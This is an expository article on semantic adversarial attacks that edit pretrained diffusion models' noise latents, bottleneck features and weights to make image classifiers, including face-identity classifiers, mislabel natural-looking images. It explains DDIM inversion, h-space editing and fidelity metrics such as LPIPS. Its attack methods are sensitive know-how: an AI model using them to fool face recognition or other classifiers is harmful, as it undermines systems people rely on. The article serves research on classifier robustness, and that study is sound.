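# Semantic adversarial examples made by editing the latent space of pretrained diffusion models

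## What is a semantic adversarial example, and how does a diffusion model generate images?

A semantic adversarial example is an image made by changing visible content, such as a facial feature, texture or colour, so that an image classifier mislabels it but people still see a natural picture of the same thing. One way to make such images is to edit the internal representations of a pretrained diffusion model, a type of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) presents two such methods. Semantic Transformation adjusts the generator's starting noise, its weights, or both, until the classifier mislabels the resulting image. Latent Masking copies selected parts of one image's noise into another's and needs no fine-tuning.

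### Adversarial examples, with and without a pixel limit

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image and returns one of $K$ labels. The image is represented as a list of numbers, with three colour values per pixel, so a 256 × 256 colour photograph is 196,608 numbers. A neural network turns these into $K$ raw scores (logits), one for each label, and $f$ returns the label with the highest score. In the main experiment of Wang, Duan and colleagues, the images are photographs of faces and the labels are 307 people.

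An adversarial example is an input that someone has built to make $f$ err. In the usual version the attacker starts with an image $x$ that the classifier gets right and looks for a nearby image $x'$ such that

$$\|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x')\neq f(x).$$

The $\ell_p$ norm measures the size of the change. With $p=2$ it is ordinary straight-line distance, and with $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single number in the list. Another common choice, $\ell_0$, counts how many numbers changed. The images within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ make up the "$\ell_p$-norm ball", and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the budget is 0.1 under $\ell_\infty$, the attacker may change every colour value in the picture by up to a tenth of its range.

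The budget stands in for a human judge, on the assumption that a tiny change can't alter what a picture shows. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) point out in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* that earlier work relied on this assumption to know the true label. The budget also rules out changes that a human judge would accept. A red car repainted blue is still a car, but a large share of the pixels have changed by far more than any reasonable budget allows.

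So they dropped the budget. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SemDiff*, restate the resulting definitions as sets, and these are the cleanest ones to work with. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of all images that look realistic to people, $\mathcal{T}$ a test dataset inside it, $f$ the target classifier (the model the attacker wants to fool), and $o$ an "oracle" that always gives the true label. Perturbation-based adversarial examples are then

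$$\mathcal{A}_p=\{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{O}\mid \exists x\in\mathcal{T}:\ \|\tilde{x}-x\|_p\le\epsilon\ \wedge\ f(x)=o(x)=o(\tilde{x})\neq f(\tilde{x})\},$$

and unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$\mathcal{A}_u=\{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{O}\mid o(\tilde{x})\neq f(\tilde{x})\}.$$

An image in $\mathcal{A}_p$ is close to some test image that the classifier labels correctly and has the same true label, but the classifier mislabels it. An image in $\mathcal{A}_u$ only has to look real and be mislabeled, so it needs no original image. $\mathcal{A}_u$ therefore contains all of $\mathcal{A}_p$, as well as every ordinary photograph that the classifier mislabels.

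Nobody has a formula for $\mathcal{O}$ or $o$, because both stand for human perception. Without the pixel budget, an attacker who claims success has to show that people still agree about what the picture is. Song, Kushman and colleagues paid five crowd workers to label each image and took the majority label. On ordinary handwritten digits, the majority matched the true label 99.6% of the time, so the procedure is sound for digits. This check is harder when the label is a person's identity, because a large enough edit to a face turns it into somebody else's.

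*SemDiff* has no separate set for semantic adversarial examples. The term comes from Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, who write $\Omega$ for the human visual system and ask for an image $x^*$ with

$$\Omega(x^*)=\Omega(x)\quad\text{and}\quad f(x^*)\neq f(x).$$

For an image that the classifier first gets right, this definition is roughly $\mathcal{A}_p$ without the distance condition. People must still see the same object as in the original image, but the attacker may change the pixels by any amount. Taken literally, the definition also includes an image with faint noise added, which is not what people mean by "semantic". In a semantic adversarial example, the attacker changes something a person could name or at least notice, such as colour, texture or the shape of a nose. The literature uses the term loosely. Wang, Duan and colleagues count even an invisible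 change as semantic if the attack uses semantic information to produce it. The narrower sense, where the visible content changes but the original category stays the same, is more useful.

### What the attacker has access to

Attacks differ in how much the attacker can learn from the target classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute the classifier's gradients, which measure how much each score would rise or fall if an input value changed slightly. Gradients make the search much easier because they show which way to adjust every pixel at once. If a generator produced the image, the attacker can also propagate the gradients back through the generator to find out how to change its inputs or weights.

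A black-box attack cannot use the target's gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses the gradients of a different model, the surrogate classifier, and hopes that images that fool the surrogate also fool the target. A score-based attack sends images to the target and uses the probabilities it returns. A decision-based attack gets only the final label, so each query provides very little information and the attacker usually needs many queries. The black-box form of Semantic Transformation takes its gradients from a surrogate, an Inception V3 network trained to recognise everyday objects.

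An attack can also be targeted, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label, or untargeted, where any wrong label will do. Untargeted attacks are easier, and Wang, Duan and colleagues report only those.

### Earlier routes to semantic attacks

The simplest method is to change an image's colours. Hosseini and Poovendran converted each image to hue, saturation and brightness, then shifted the hue of every pixel by one random amount and the saturation by another. They left the brightness alone because they reasoned that people recognise objects mainly by shape, and brightness carries most of the shape. They tried up to 1,000 random shifts per image and stopped at the first wrong label, which makes this a decision-based attack with only two numbers to search over. The accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, fell from 93.6% to 5.7% on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.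 It mislabelled more than 14% of images on the first try. A network trained to withstand small perturbations did little better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training on colour-shifted images raised accuracy under attack to 69.1%, but the researchers expected that network to remain vulnerable to other semantic changes.

*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing unrestricted adversarial examples on people, lists this as the first colour-based unrestricted attack. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) describes several later attacks: ReColorAdv changes all pixels of one colour to the same new colour, tAdv blends in the texture of another image, and EdgeFool sharpens edge details.

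The other route is to edit a compact code for the image and use a neural network to turn that code into an image. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image, and it is trained against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. Song, Kushman and colleagues searched over $z$ for images that a GAN generated as one digit but a classifier labeled as another. One of the classifiers they attacked had a mathematical guarantee that perturbations within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 could change its prediction on at most 5.8% of test images. They produced 1,000 images per digit that fooled it, and human judges accepted 88.8% of these as the intended digit. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers only images within that budget of a test image, because the generated images were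 outside it.

In *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (2020), Wang, Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the diffusion attacks, wanted more control over what changed. They trained an autoencoder (a pair of networks that compress an image to a short code and rebuild it) so that individual entries of the code each matched one feature. They could make a classifier label a "7" as a "1" by adjusting only line thickness. Their budget limited changes to the code instead of the pixels.

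According to Wang, Duan and colleagues, the GAN attacks needed either a dataset with human-labelled attributes, such as age, or thousands of queries. One decision-based method, LatentHSJA, uses 20,000 queries per image by default. Dai and colleagues add that GAN attacks mostly used small datasets and produced poor-looking images at high resolution. Diffusion models generate better images, and anyone can download a pretrained one.

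Researchers compare attacks using a few standard measures. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images that the target classifier gets wrong. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and Kernel Inception Distance (KID) use different statistics to compare a set of attacked images with a set of real ones, based on a neural network's features. Lower is better for both. LPIPS also uses network features, but it measures the distance between two individual images and is meant to track human judgement of similarity.

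### From a photograph to noise

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. To train it, one first needs a way of adding noise, and the standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, which everyone shortens to DDPM. Start with a clean image $x_0$. At each step $t$ from 1 to $T$, shrink the current image very slightly and add a little Gaussian noise:

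$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1}+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,w_t .$$

Here $w_t$ is fresh random noise and $\beta_t$ is a small number, fixed in advance, that sets how much of it goes in. A sum of Gaussian noises is itself Gaussian, so there is no need to go through the steps one at a time. A single formula jumps straight to any noise level:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;w,\qquad \bar\alpha_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s).$$

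The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). Ho and colleagues used $T=1000$ steps, with $\beta_t$ increasing linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With these values, the mixture at step 500 is about 0.28 times the picture plus 0.96 times the noise. By step 1,000, the weight on the picture is about 0.006, too small for a person to recognize the picture.

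Each noisy image $x_t$ is called a *noise latent*, and $x_T$ is the noisiest one. A noise latent has the same dimensions as the image, whereas the latent code in a typical GAN is a short vector with no spatial layout.

A word of warning for anyone reading the original papers: some of them, including *SemDiff*, write the cumulative product as $\alpha_t$ without the bar.

### From noise to a picture

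The neural network in a diffusion model, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, takes a noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise in it. (The $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with the attacker's budget; both uses of the letter are standard, unfortunately.) Training is simple. Pick a random training image, a random step and some random noise, mix them with the formula above, ask the network for the noise, and nudge its weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error

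$$\|w-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2 .$$

The network is usually a U-Net, which shrinks the image to small, coarse feature maps and then expands it back to full size. Editing the deepest of those maps, called the bottleneck features, is a convenient way to change attributes such as a smile.

A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the picture. Rearranging the mixing formula gives an estimate of the clean image at any step:

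$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

This estimate is unreliable when there is a lot of noise. The formula multiplies any error in the predicted noise by about 3.4 at step 500 of the schedule above, and by more than 150 at step 1,000. This is why the model removes noise gradually instead of going from pure noise to a finished picture in one step. Still, $\hat{x}_0$ has no deliberately added noise left in it, and Dai and colleagues find that it works better than $x_t$ as input to a classifier during generation.

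To generate an image the DDPM way, draw $x_T$ as pure random noise and repeat, from $t=T$ down to 1,

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z .$$

The expression in brackets removes a small part of the predicted noise. The last term adds fresh noise $z$, scaled by $\sigma_t$, at every step except the final one. Because of this fresh noise, two runs from the same $x_T$ produce different images, so even careful edits to $x_T$ would give an attacker little control over the result.

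### Why DDIM sampling can be deterministic

Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) fixed this in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, although their main concern was speed. They reported that a DDPM took about 20 hours to generate 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, while a GAN took less than a minute on the same graphics card.

Their starting point was an observation about the training loss. It depends only on how each $x_t$ relates to the clean image $x_0$. It does not depend on how $x_t$ relates to $x_{t-1}$. Plenty of different noising processes agree on the former and differ on the latter, so one trained network can serve all of them, with no retraining. Each process comes with its own way of sampling, and the whole family has the form

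$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\sigma_t z .$$

The step estimates the clean picture, then adds noise back at the slightly lower level for step $t-1$. Most of this noise is what the network has just predicted, and only the $\sigma_t z$ term is random. One choice of $\sigma_t$ gives DDPM. Setting $\sigma_t=0$ at every step removes the randomness and gives DDIM.

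DDIM is deterministic, meaning that the starting noise $x_T$ and the network's weights completely determine the final image. Blending two starting noises gives a sensible in-between image. Sampling can also skip most of the steps, which made it 10 to 50 times faster in the original tests. Wang, Duan and colleagues chose DDIM for their attacks because it is deterministic, and they ran it with 40 steps.

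The chain from $x_T$ to the picture is then a fixed sequence of differentiable operations, so an attacker can attach a classifier to the end and backpropagate from its scores to the starting noise or the diffusion model's weights. Semantic Transformation depends on this. To alter an existing photograph, the attacker also needs the starting noise that corresponds to it, and DDIM inversion offers a way to find it. With $\sigma_t=0$, the DDIM step closely resembles a standard numerical method for solving a differential equation, and DDIM inversion runs that method in reverse, from picture to noise.

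### Pixels or compressed codes

The methods described so far work directly on pixels, as do the models in the 2023 attacks. This takes a lot of computation for large images, because the network has to process every pixel at every step. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) argued in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that much of this computation is wasted, because most of the information in a digital image is detail that people can't perceive.

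Their solution was to compress the image first. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns the image $x$ into a smaller grid of numbers $z=\mathcal{E}(x)$, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns that grid back into an image. With a downsampling factor of 8, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid, with 64 times fewer positions. The diffusion model does all its noising and denoising on $z$, with the same training loss as before, and the decoder runs once at the end. A text prompt can also steer the denoising. Stable Diffusion works this way.

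"Latent" has more than one meaning in this literature. The autoencoder latent $z$ is a compressed version of a clean image. Noise latents are noisy versions of $z$ in a latent diffusion model, or of the image itself in a pixel-space model. Latent Masking is straightforward in pixel space because each patch of the noise latent lines up with a patch of the picture, so copying one more or less copies the other. Compression also makes it harder for an attacker to stay close to an original photograph, because the autoencoder loses some detail before the attack has changed anything.

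Large text-to-image systems still usually use compressed codes, according to Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026) in *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They trained the same architecture on compressed codes and on pixels, using the same data. The pixel version learned more slowly and did not catch up with the same amount of compute. When they trained on compressed codes first and then switched to pixels, the resulting model roughly matched the latent model and generated images 3.18 to 4.75 times faster. Pixel-space models may well be coming back into use.

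The formulas are also changing. The models in that study replace the square-root mixture with a straight line between noise and image, and their networks predict the clean image, or the velocity along the line, instead of the noise. An attack based on the DDPM and DDIM equations needs some reworking to run on these models.

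## Where does a diffusion model hold the meaning of an image?

An attacker can edit a picture at four places in a diffusion model: the noise latent, the bottleneck features, the autoencoder latent (if the model has one) and the text embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt. The kind of change this makes to the final image depends on where the attacker makes the edit and when during denoising it takes effect.

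The timing matters because a diffusion model generally forms large features before small ones. The early, noisy steps settle the layout, such as where the head is and which way it faces, and the late steps fill in skin texture and stray hairs. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) tracked this by using LPIPS to compare the model's running estimate of the clean image with the finished picture. On faces, the estimate showed nearly all the visual attributes after about half of the 1,000 steps. *Semantics Lead the Way* (Pan, Feng and colleagues) describes the same order in latent diffusion models, although in those models the structure forms only slightly before the fine texture.

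| Place | What a small change does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Noise latent at the first step ($x_T$) | Can alter anything in the picture, in ways that are hard to predict | From the start, so it can affect layout |
| Noise latent at a late step | Alters local detail | After the model has settled the layout |
| Bottleneck features | Alters an attribute such as age, pose or a smile, and mostly spares the background | At any step, but editors mainly use the early ones |
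| Autoencoder latent (clean) | Alters colour and texture in the matching patch | After denoising, just before decoding |
| Text embedding | Pulls the picture towards a different description, often with side effects | At every step where the model uses the prompt |

### How little of a photograph survives random noising

To edit an existing photograph, the attacker first needs a noise latent for it. The obvious way to get one is the mixing formula, which adds random noise to the photograph in a single jump. On the standard 1,000-step schedule from the DDPM paper, this destroys almost everything. The schedule is still in use: *CASL* (2026) has it in a face-editing baseline. At the last step,

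$$\bar\alpha_T\approx 4.0\times10^{-5},\qquad x_T\approx 0.0064\,x_0+0.99998\,w .$$

If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in these models, the difference between a black pixel and a white one shrinks from 2 to about 0.013, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Reducing the noise in one pixel to the size of that difference would require averaging about 6,200 separately noised copies of the photograph.

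Combining many pixels helps a little. The average over a whole 256 × 256 image would still separate an all-white picture from an all-black one, but facial features would be almost undetectable. Two photographs might differ only in the nose, by 0.2 in every colour value across a patch of 32 × 32 pixels. An ideal detector that had both photographs and had to guess which one was under the noise would be right about 51% of the time.

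So if an attacker noises a photograph this way and then denoises it, the result is a realistic face, but almost certainly somebody else's. One way out is to stop at a less noisy step:

| Step | Weight on the picture | Weight on the noise | Black–white difference, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 2.8 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
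| 1,000 | 0.0064 | 1.00 | 0.013 |

At step 300 the broad shapes are still there, and the model only has to fill in the detail. *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attack that works this way. It adds noise up to a chosen strength, searches for the random draw that most disrupts the classifier, and then repeats the noising and denoising at lower and lower strengths. Starting late limits what the attacker can change, because the layout is mostly fixed by then.

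### DDIM inversion

The other way out is to choose the noise instead of drawing it at random. Because DDIM sampling is deterministic, DDIM inversion can start from the picture and work out which $x_T$ leads to it. Each step estimates the clean image, then mixes it with the predicted noise at the next *higher* noise level:

$$x_{t+1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\hat{x}_0(x_t)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

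This formula only approximately reverses a sampling step. Undoing the step from $x_{t+1}$ to $x_t$ exactly would require the network's noise prediction at $x_{t+1}$, but the attacker is still trying to find $x_{t+1}$, so the formula uses the prediction at $x_t$ instead. The approximation is good when neighbouring latents are similar and worse when the sampler skips steps. With 40 steps spread over the full schedule, each jump covers about 25 noise levels.

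Inversion works well in practice. Kwon and colleagues call it nearly perfect, though they could see some noise in the rebuilt images when they zoomed in. But rebuilding a photograph is easier than editing it. *SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks which perturb an inverted latent often distort the image's meaning, and it switches to a different inversion based on DDPM. The later discussion of fidelity considers how much quality an attacker loses to inversion errors.

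An inverted $x_T$ looks like static, just as a randomly noised one does, and the photograph still has only a tiny weight in it. But the model turns this particular pattern of static back into the photograph, so the noise itself now holds the information about details such as the nose.

### Which of the two do the 2023 attacks use?

Wang and colleagues' account is confusing on this point. In their main text and both algorithms, they obtain $x_T$ from the random mixing formula, but they then write in the main text that they use DDIM for both diffusion (from image to noise) and sampling. They also blame "Gaussian noise added during the sampling process" for changes outside the area they meant to edit, which doesn't fit with deterministic sampling.

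Inversion is by far the more likely reading, because the image-to-noise process runs in 40 steps and the mixing formula needs only one. The results also support inversion. Latent Masking does no fine-tuning, so it could not restore a face that random noise had wiped out, yet its output keeps most of the original person's features. Semantic Transformation, when it has the target's gradients, changes only a small area of the face. Neither result is plausible if the attack begins from fully random noise. The random mixing formula would make sense only if $x_T$ meant a much less noisy step than the last one. With the standard schedule, implementing the algorithms literally would produce faces of different people.

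### The bottleneck and the asymmetric reverse process

Inversion gives the attacker a starting point but doesn't show which way to move from it. Kwon and colleagues looked for a latent space whose directions have meanings, such as "more smile", and that can be used without retraining the diffusion model.

Two simple ideas fail. One is to optimise $x_T$ until the picture matches a text description, which, according to earlier work they cite, gives distorted images or the wrong edit. The other is to shift the network's noise prediction at every step. To see why that does so little, split the deterministic DDIM step into two parts:

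$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t+D_t,\qquad P_t=\hat{x}_0,\qquad D_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

$P_t$ is the estimate of the clean image, and $D_t$ is the noise that the sampler puts back. Now add a shift $\Delta\epsilon$ to the predicted noise. The sampler subtracts more noise when it estimates the clean image, but then it also puts more noise back. The net change is

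$$\Delta x_{t-1}=\left(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}-\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\right)\Delta\epsilon .$$

At step 500 of the standard schedule, the bracket is 0.9595 − 0.9648, or about −0.005. If the shift enters only $P_t$, the first term disappears and the coefficient is −0.965, which is about 180 times larger in magnitude.

So they put the edit into $P_t$ and leave $D_t$ alone. They call this the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. They also make the edit inside the network, not in its output. If $h_t$ stands for the bottleneck features at step $t$ and $\Delta h_t$ for the shift added to them, the step becomes

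$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;P_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t\,|\,\Delta h_t)\big)+D_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big).$$

At each step, the network runs once with the shift and once without it. In a U-Net for 256 × 256 images, the bottleneck is an 8 × 8 grid with 512 channels, or 32,768 numbers, a sixth as many as in the image. Kwon and colleagues call the space of these features *h-space*. When they shifted other layers instead, the first six barely changed the picture, those on either side of the bottleneck worked but were hard to tune, and the ones after that produced severe artefacts.

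A small network, trained for each attribute, takes $h_t$ and $t$ and outputs the shift $\Delta h_t$. One part of its loss uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to reward changes in the direction from "face" to "smiling face". The other part penalises changes to the estimated clean image. Training used 1,000 images and took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

The method applies the shift only in the early denoising steps, which count down from 1,000. For a smile, it stops at step 513. Bigger changes need more of the denoising process, so turning a photograph into a Pixar-style painting takes until step 446, and into a Frida Kahlo self-portrait until step 321. In the last 167 steps, the method adds a little random noise, which sharpens the detail without changing the content much.

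The cancellation argument covers only a single step, and the uncancelled remainders can add up over hundreds of steps if the shifts all point the same way. The remainders are also larger when the sampler skips steps. With jumps of 25 noise levels, the remainder around step 500 is roughly an eighth of the effect of a one-sided shift. This probably explains why edits still worked in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023), which applied the shift to both $P_t$ and $D_t$. The paper found that shifting only one term makes an edit stronger, but that shifting both is sufficient and saves one of the two network runs.

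### Are the directions linear and reusable?

An attacker would like to find a single shift for "more smile" and use it on every face, at any strength. This mostly works in h-space. Kwon and colleagues optimised a shift on one face and found that it made other faces smile too, while a shift found in the predicted noise distorted them. Averaging the shifts from 20 images gave almost the same result as using each image's own. Doubling a shift strengthened the attribute, adding two shifts combined their attributes, and reversing the smile shift removed the smile, although Kwon and colleagues had never trained it to do so.

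Haas and colleagues got similar results without any text. They generated many faces, recorded the bottleneck features, and ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most. Several of the top directions corresponded to pose, gender, age and smile. Random steps of the same size made only minor changes, and larger ones quickly ruined the image. This control shows that not every direction in h-space produces a sensible edit. With a second method, they searched for the directions that most change one particular image. They found smaller edits, such as closing the eyes, that also worked on other faces.

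The search still needs guidance to find meaningful directions. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a network to find directions that are easy to tell apart. On handwritten digits, the network first learned to push every image towards a fixed, meaningless pattern. Adding a discriminator, as in a GAN, corrected this.

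The linearity has limits. *GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo et al., 2026) points out that adding a shift usually changes the size (the norm) of the bottleneck features. A shift at right angles to $h_t$ makes the features 2% larger if it is a fifth of the length of $h_t$, and 12% larger if it is half the length. The sizes of the bottleneck features and the skip-connection features are normally correlated, so a mismatch causes visible artefacts. *GeoNaviDiff* instead rotates the features, which leaves their size unchanged. It also criticises h-space for having no ready-made set of controls, which is why Asyrp needs a separate small network for each attribute.

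The evidence is also strongest on narrow datasets, especially faces. When Kwon and colleagues tried a model trained on ImageNet, a dataset of a thousand everyday categories, the edits worked but h-space did not divide neatly by category. Images of one orange, a pile of oranges and a sliced orange had different features, so the researchers had to collect similar images to find a usable direction. An attacker who finds a clean direction for portraits may not find an equally clean one for fruit.

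### What the bottleneck leaves out

Bottleneck features determine only part of an image. Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck features of two generated faces at every step, while keeping each image's starting noise and added noise fixed. High-level content such as gender swapped, but the backgrounds did not. This is because the U-Net's skip connections carry information around the bottleneck from the early layers to the late ones, so the output depends on $x_t$ as well as $h_t$.

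This partly helps an attacker, because edits in h-space tend to leave the background alone, but it also makes some changes hard to produce. Kwon and colleagues say that their edits seldom affect the overall style or the objects around the main one. This limit may come more from their training method than from the bottleneck. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a shift on hundreds of paintings by one artist and used it to transfer the artist's general style. They used a latent diffusion model, and Kwon and colleagues had been unsure whether h-space would have the same meaning in that kind of model.

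A latent diffusion model gives the attacker two more places to edit. One is the clean autoencoder latent, a grid in which each position covers a patch of 8 × 8 pixels if the downsampling factor is 8. A small change there mostly alters the colour or texture of that patch. This edit comes after the last denoising step, so the diffusion model can't make the result look more natural. Attackers can avoid this problem by editing a noisy version of the grid, but that is the same as editing a noise latent.

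The text embedding has the opposite problem, since it controls meaning, but only coarsely. Sun and colleagues note that text control is only as precise as the available descriptions, and that a vague description causes unintended changes. For example, Lee and colleagues note that prompts naming an artist tend to reproduce the textures and compositions of a few famous works.

### Does $x_T$ carry meaning?

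Semantic Transformation and Latent Masking both edit $x_T$. Wang and colleagues justify this by citing Kwon and colleagues for the claim that $x_T$ contains semantic information about the original image. The citation doesn't support that claim. Kwon and colleagues were writing about bottleneck features, and they say that their semantic space "is different from the intermediate latent variables in the diffusion process". They give direct editing of $x_T$ as an example of what does not work.

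By contrast, Dai and colleagues, whose *SemDiff* attack adjusts named attributes in h-space, argue that random noise dominates the noise latents, so attacking them changes low-level pixel patterns rather than attributes. Latents from early in denoising are also too noisy to give an accurate gradient, so previous attacks mostly perturbed the late ones, where only local detail can still change.

That criticism is fair for the attacks it was aimed at, which perturb the latents during sampling, but less convincing for an attack that sends gradients back from the finished picture to $x_T$. *End to End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) does this for image generation. Its method generates the full picture and propagates the classifier's gradients through the whole chain to the starting noise, instead of relying on the one-step estimate of the clean image. Semantic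 Transformation does much the same, and in the white-box setting it can fool a face classifier by changing $x_T$ alone.

With DDIM and fixed weights, $x_T$ determines the entire image, so it must carry the image's content in some form. The first bottleneck features $h_T$ are computed from $x_T$, so they can't contain any information about the image that $x_T$ lacks. Blending two starting noises also produces sensible in-between images, which would be surprising if the content were too scrambled to use. But fooling a classifier by changing $x_T$ doesn't prove that $x_T$ has meaningful directions, because a meaningless change can fool a classifier too.

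$x_T$ lacks a convenient layout, and nobody in this literature has found a "smile" direction in it that works on every face. Zhang and colleagues describe the closest method, which finds meaningful directions in the noise latents $x_t$ of one image at a time by checking which changes most affect the bottleneck features. For many attributes, averaging those directions over many images fails to give a general one, and strong edits require many small, computationally intensive steps.

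Wang and colleagues are right that editing $x_T$ can change the content of a picture, but it is a poor place to look for named attributes, as Dai and colleagues argue. An attacker who works in $x_T$ has to search again for each photograph and has little control over what changes, because the classifier's gradient determines the change. Whether the result looks like a different nose or a smudge depends on the loss function and on how large an edit the attacker makes.

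## How is the fidelity of an adversarial image measured?

The fidelity of an attacked image covers whether it looks like a real photograph, whether it is close to the original, and whether a person would still give it the original label. An image can meet one of these criteria and fail another, as with a sharp, natural portrait of the wrong person, or a blurred copy of the original that keeps its label but doesn't look real.

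| Question | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Does it look real? | FID, KID | A set of attacked images with a set of real ones |
| Does it look real? | BRISQUE | One image with the usual statistics of photographs |
| Does it look real? | Human ratings | One image with a person's idea of an unedited photograph |
| Is it close to the original? | PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS | The attacked image with its own original |
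| Would a person keep the label? | Human labels | People's label for the attacked image with the original label |

Wang and colleagues measured fidelity with FID and KID, so their scores mainly concern realism.

### Closeness to the original: PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the average squared pixel difference (MSE) on a logarithmic scale, where $M$ is the largest possible pixel value:

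$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

A higher PSNR means the edited image is closer to the original. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening every value in a 256 × 256 image by 0.1 gives an MSE of 0.01 and a PSNR of 20 decibels. Painting a black patch of 26 × 26 pixels white, and changing nothing else, also gives a PSNR of about 20. The brightened image looks nearly the same as the original, but the white patch might have covered an important detail, such as an eye.

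The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows at the same position in the two images. Zheng (2023), in *Latent Magic*, gives a formula that is the product of two fractions:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}.$$

The first fraction compares the average brightness $\mu$ of the two windows. The second compares their patterns of light and dark, using the variance $\sigma^2$ of each window and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ between the two windows. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by nearly zero. The score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

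SSIM barely penalizes the brightening, which scores about 0.98 if the picture is mid-grey on average. Inside the painted patch, SSIM correctly drops almost to 0. But with the usual 11-pixel window, only about 2% of the windows touch the patch, so the average for the whole image is also about 0.98. This averaging is a problem when judging attacks that change only part of a face.

Zheng adds that a PSNR or SSIM score means little without a baseline. If an attack works through an autoencoder, compression alone makes the image less similar to the original. Zheng therefore encodes and decodes the unattacked photographs, records their SSIM, and measures how much further the attack lowers it.

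LPIPS compares network features instead of pixels. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, run both images through a pretrained network and compare the feature maps at several layers:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_l\odot\left(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y'^{\,l}_{hw}\right)\right\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the feature vector at position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and $H_l\times W_l$ is the size of that layer's feature map. The weights $w_l$ set how much each feature counts. A lower score means the two images are closer.

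Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements to set the weights. Online workers saw an image patch and two distorted versions of it, and picked the version closer to the original. Network features matched these choices far better than PSNR or SSIM. According to *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks* (2023), these features come close to human performance on this dataset.

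But the dataset is a poor match for semantic attacks. Zhang and colleagues used patches of only 64 × 64 pixels, partly so that people would judge low-level similarity and not be influenced by what the picture showed. They applied distortions such as blur, noise, colour shifts and compression. Good performance on these doesn't establish that LPIPS can measure whether a face with an edited nose still looks like the same person.

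### Can LPIPS itself be fooled?

LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity, can itself be fooled because it relies on the same kind of network that adversarial examples fool. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took 12,227 cases from a dataset of human similarity judgments in which all five people had picked the same one of two images as closer to an original. They then altered that image as slightly as possible until the metric being tested ranked it as the more distant one. Every metric they tested was vulnerable, including LPIPS and older hand-designed ones. Changes made to fool LPIPS also fooled other metrics.

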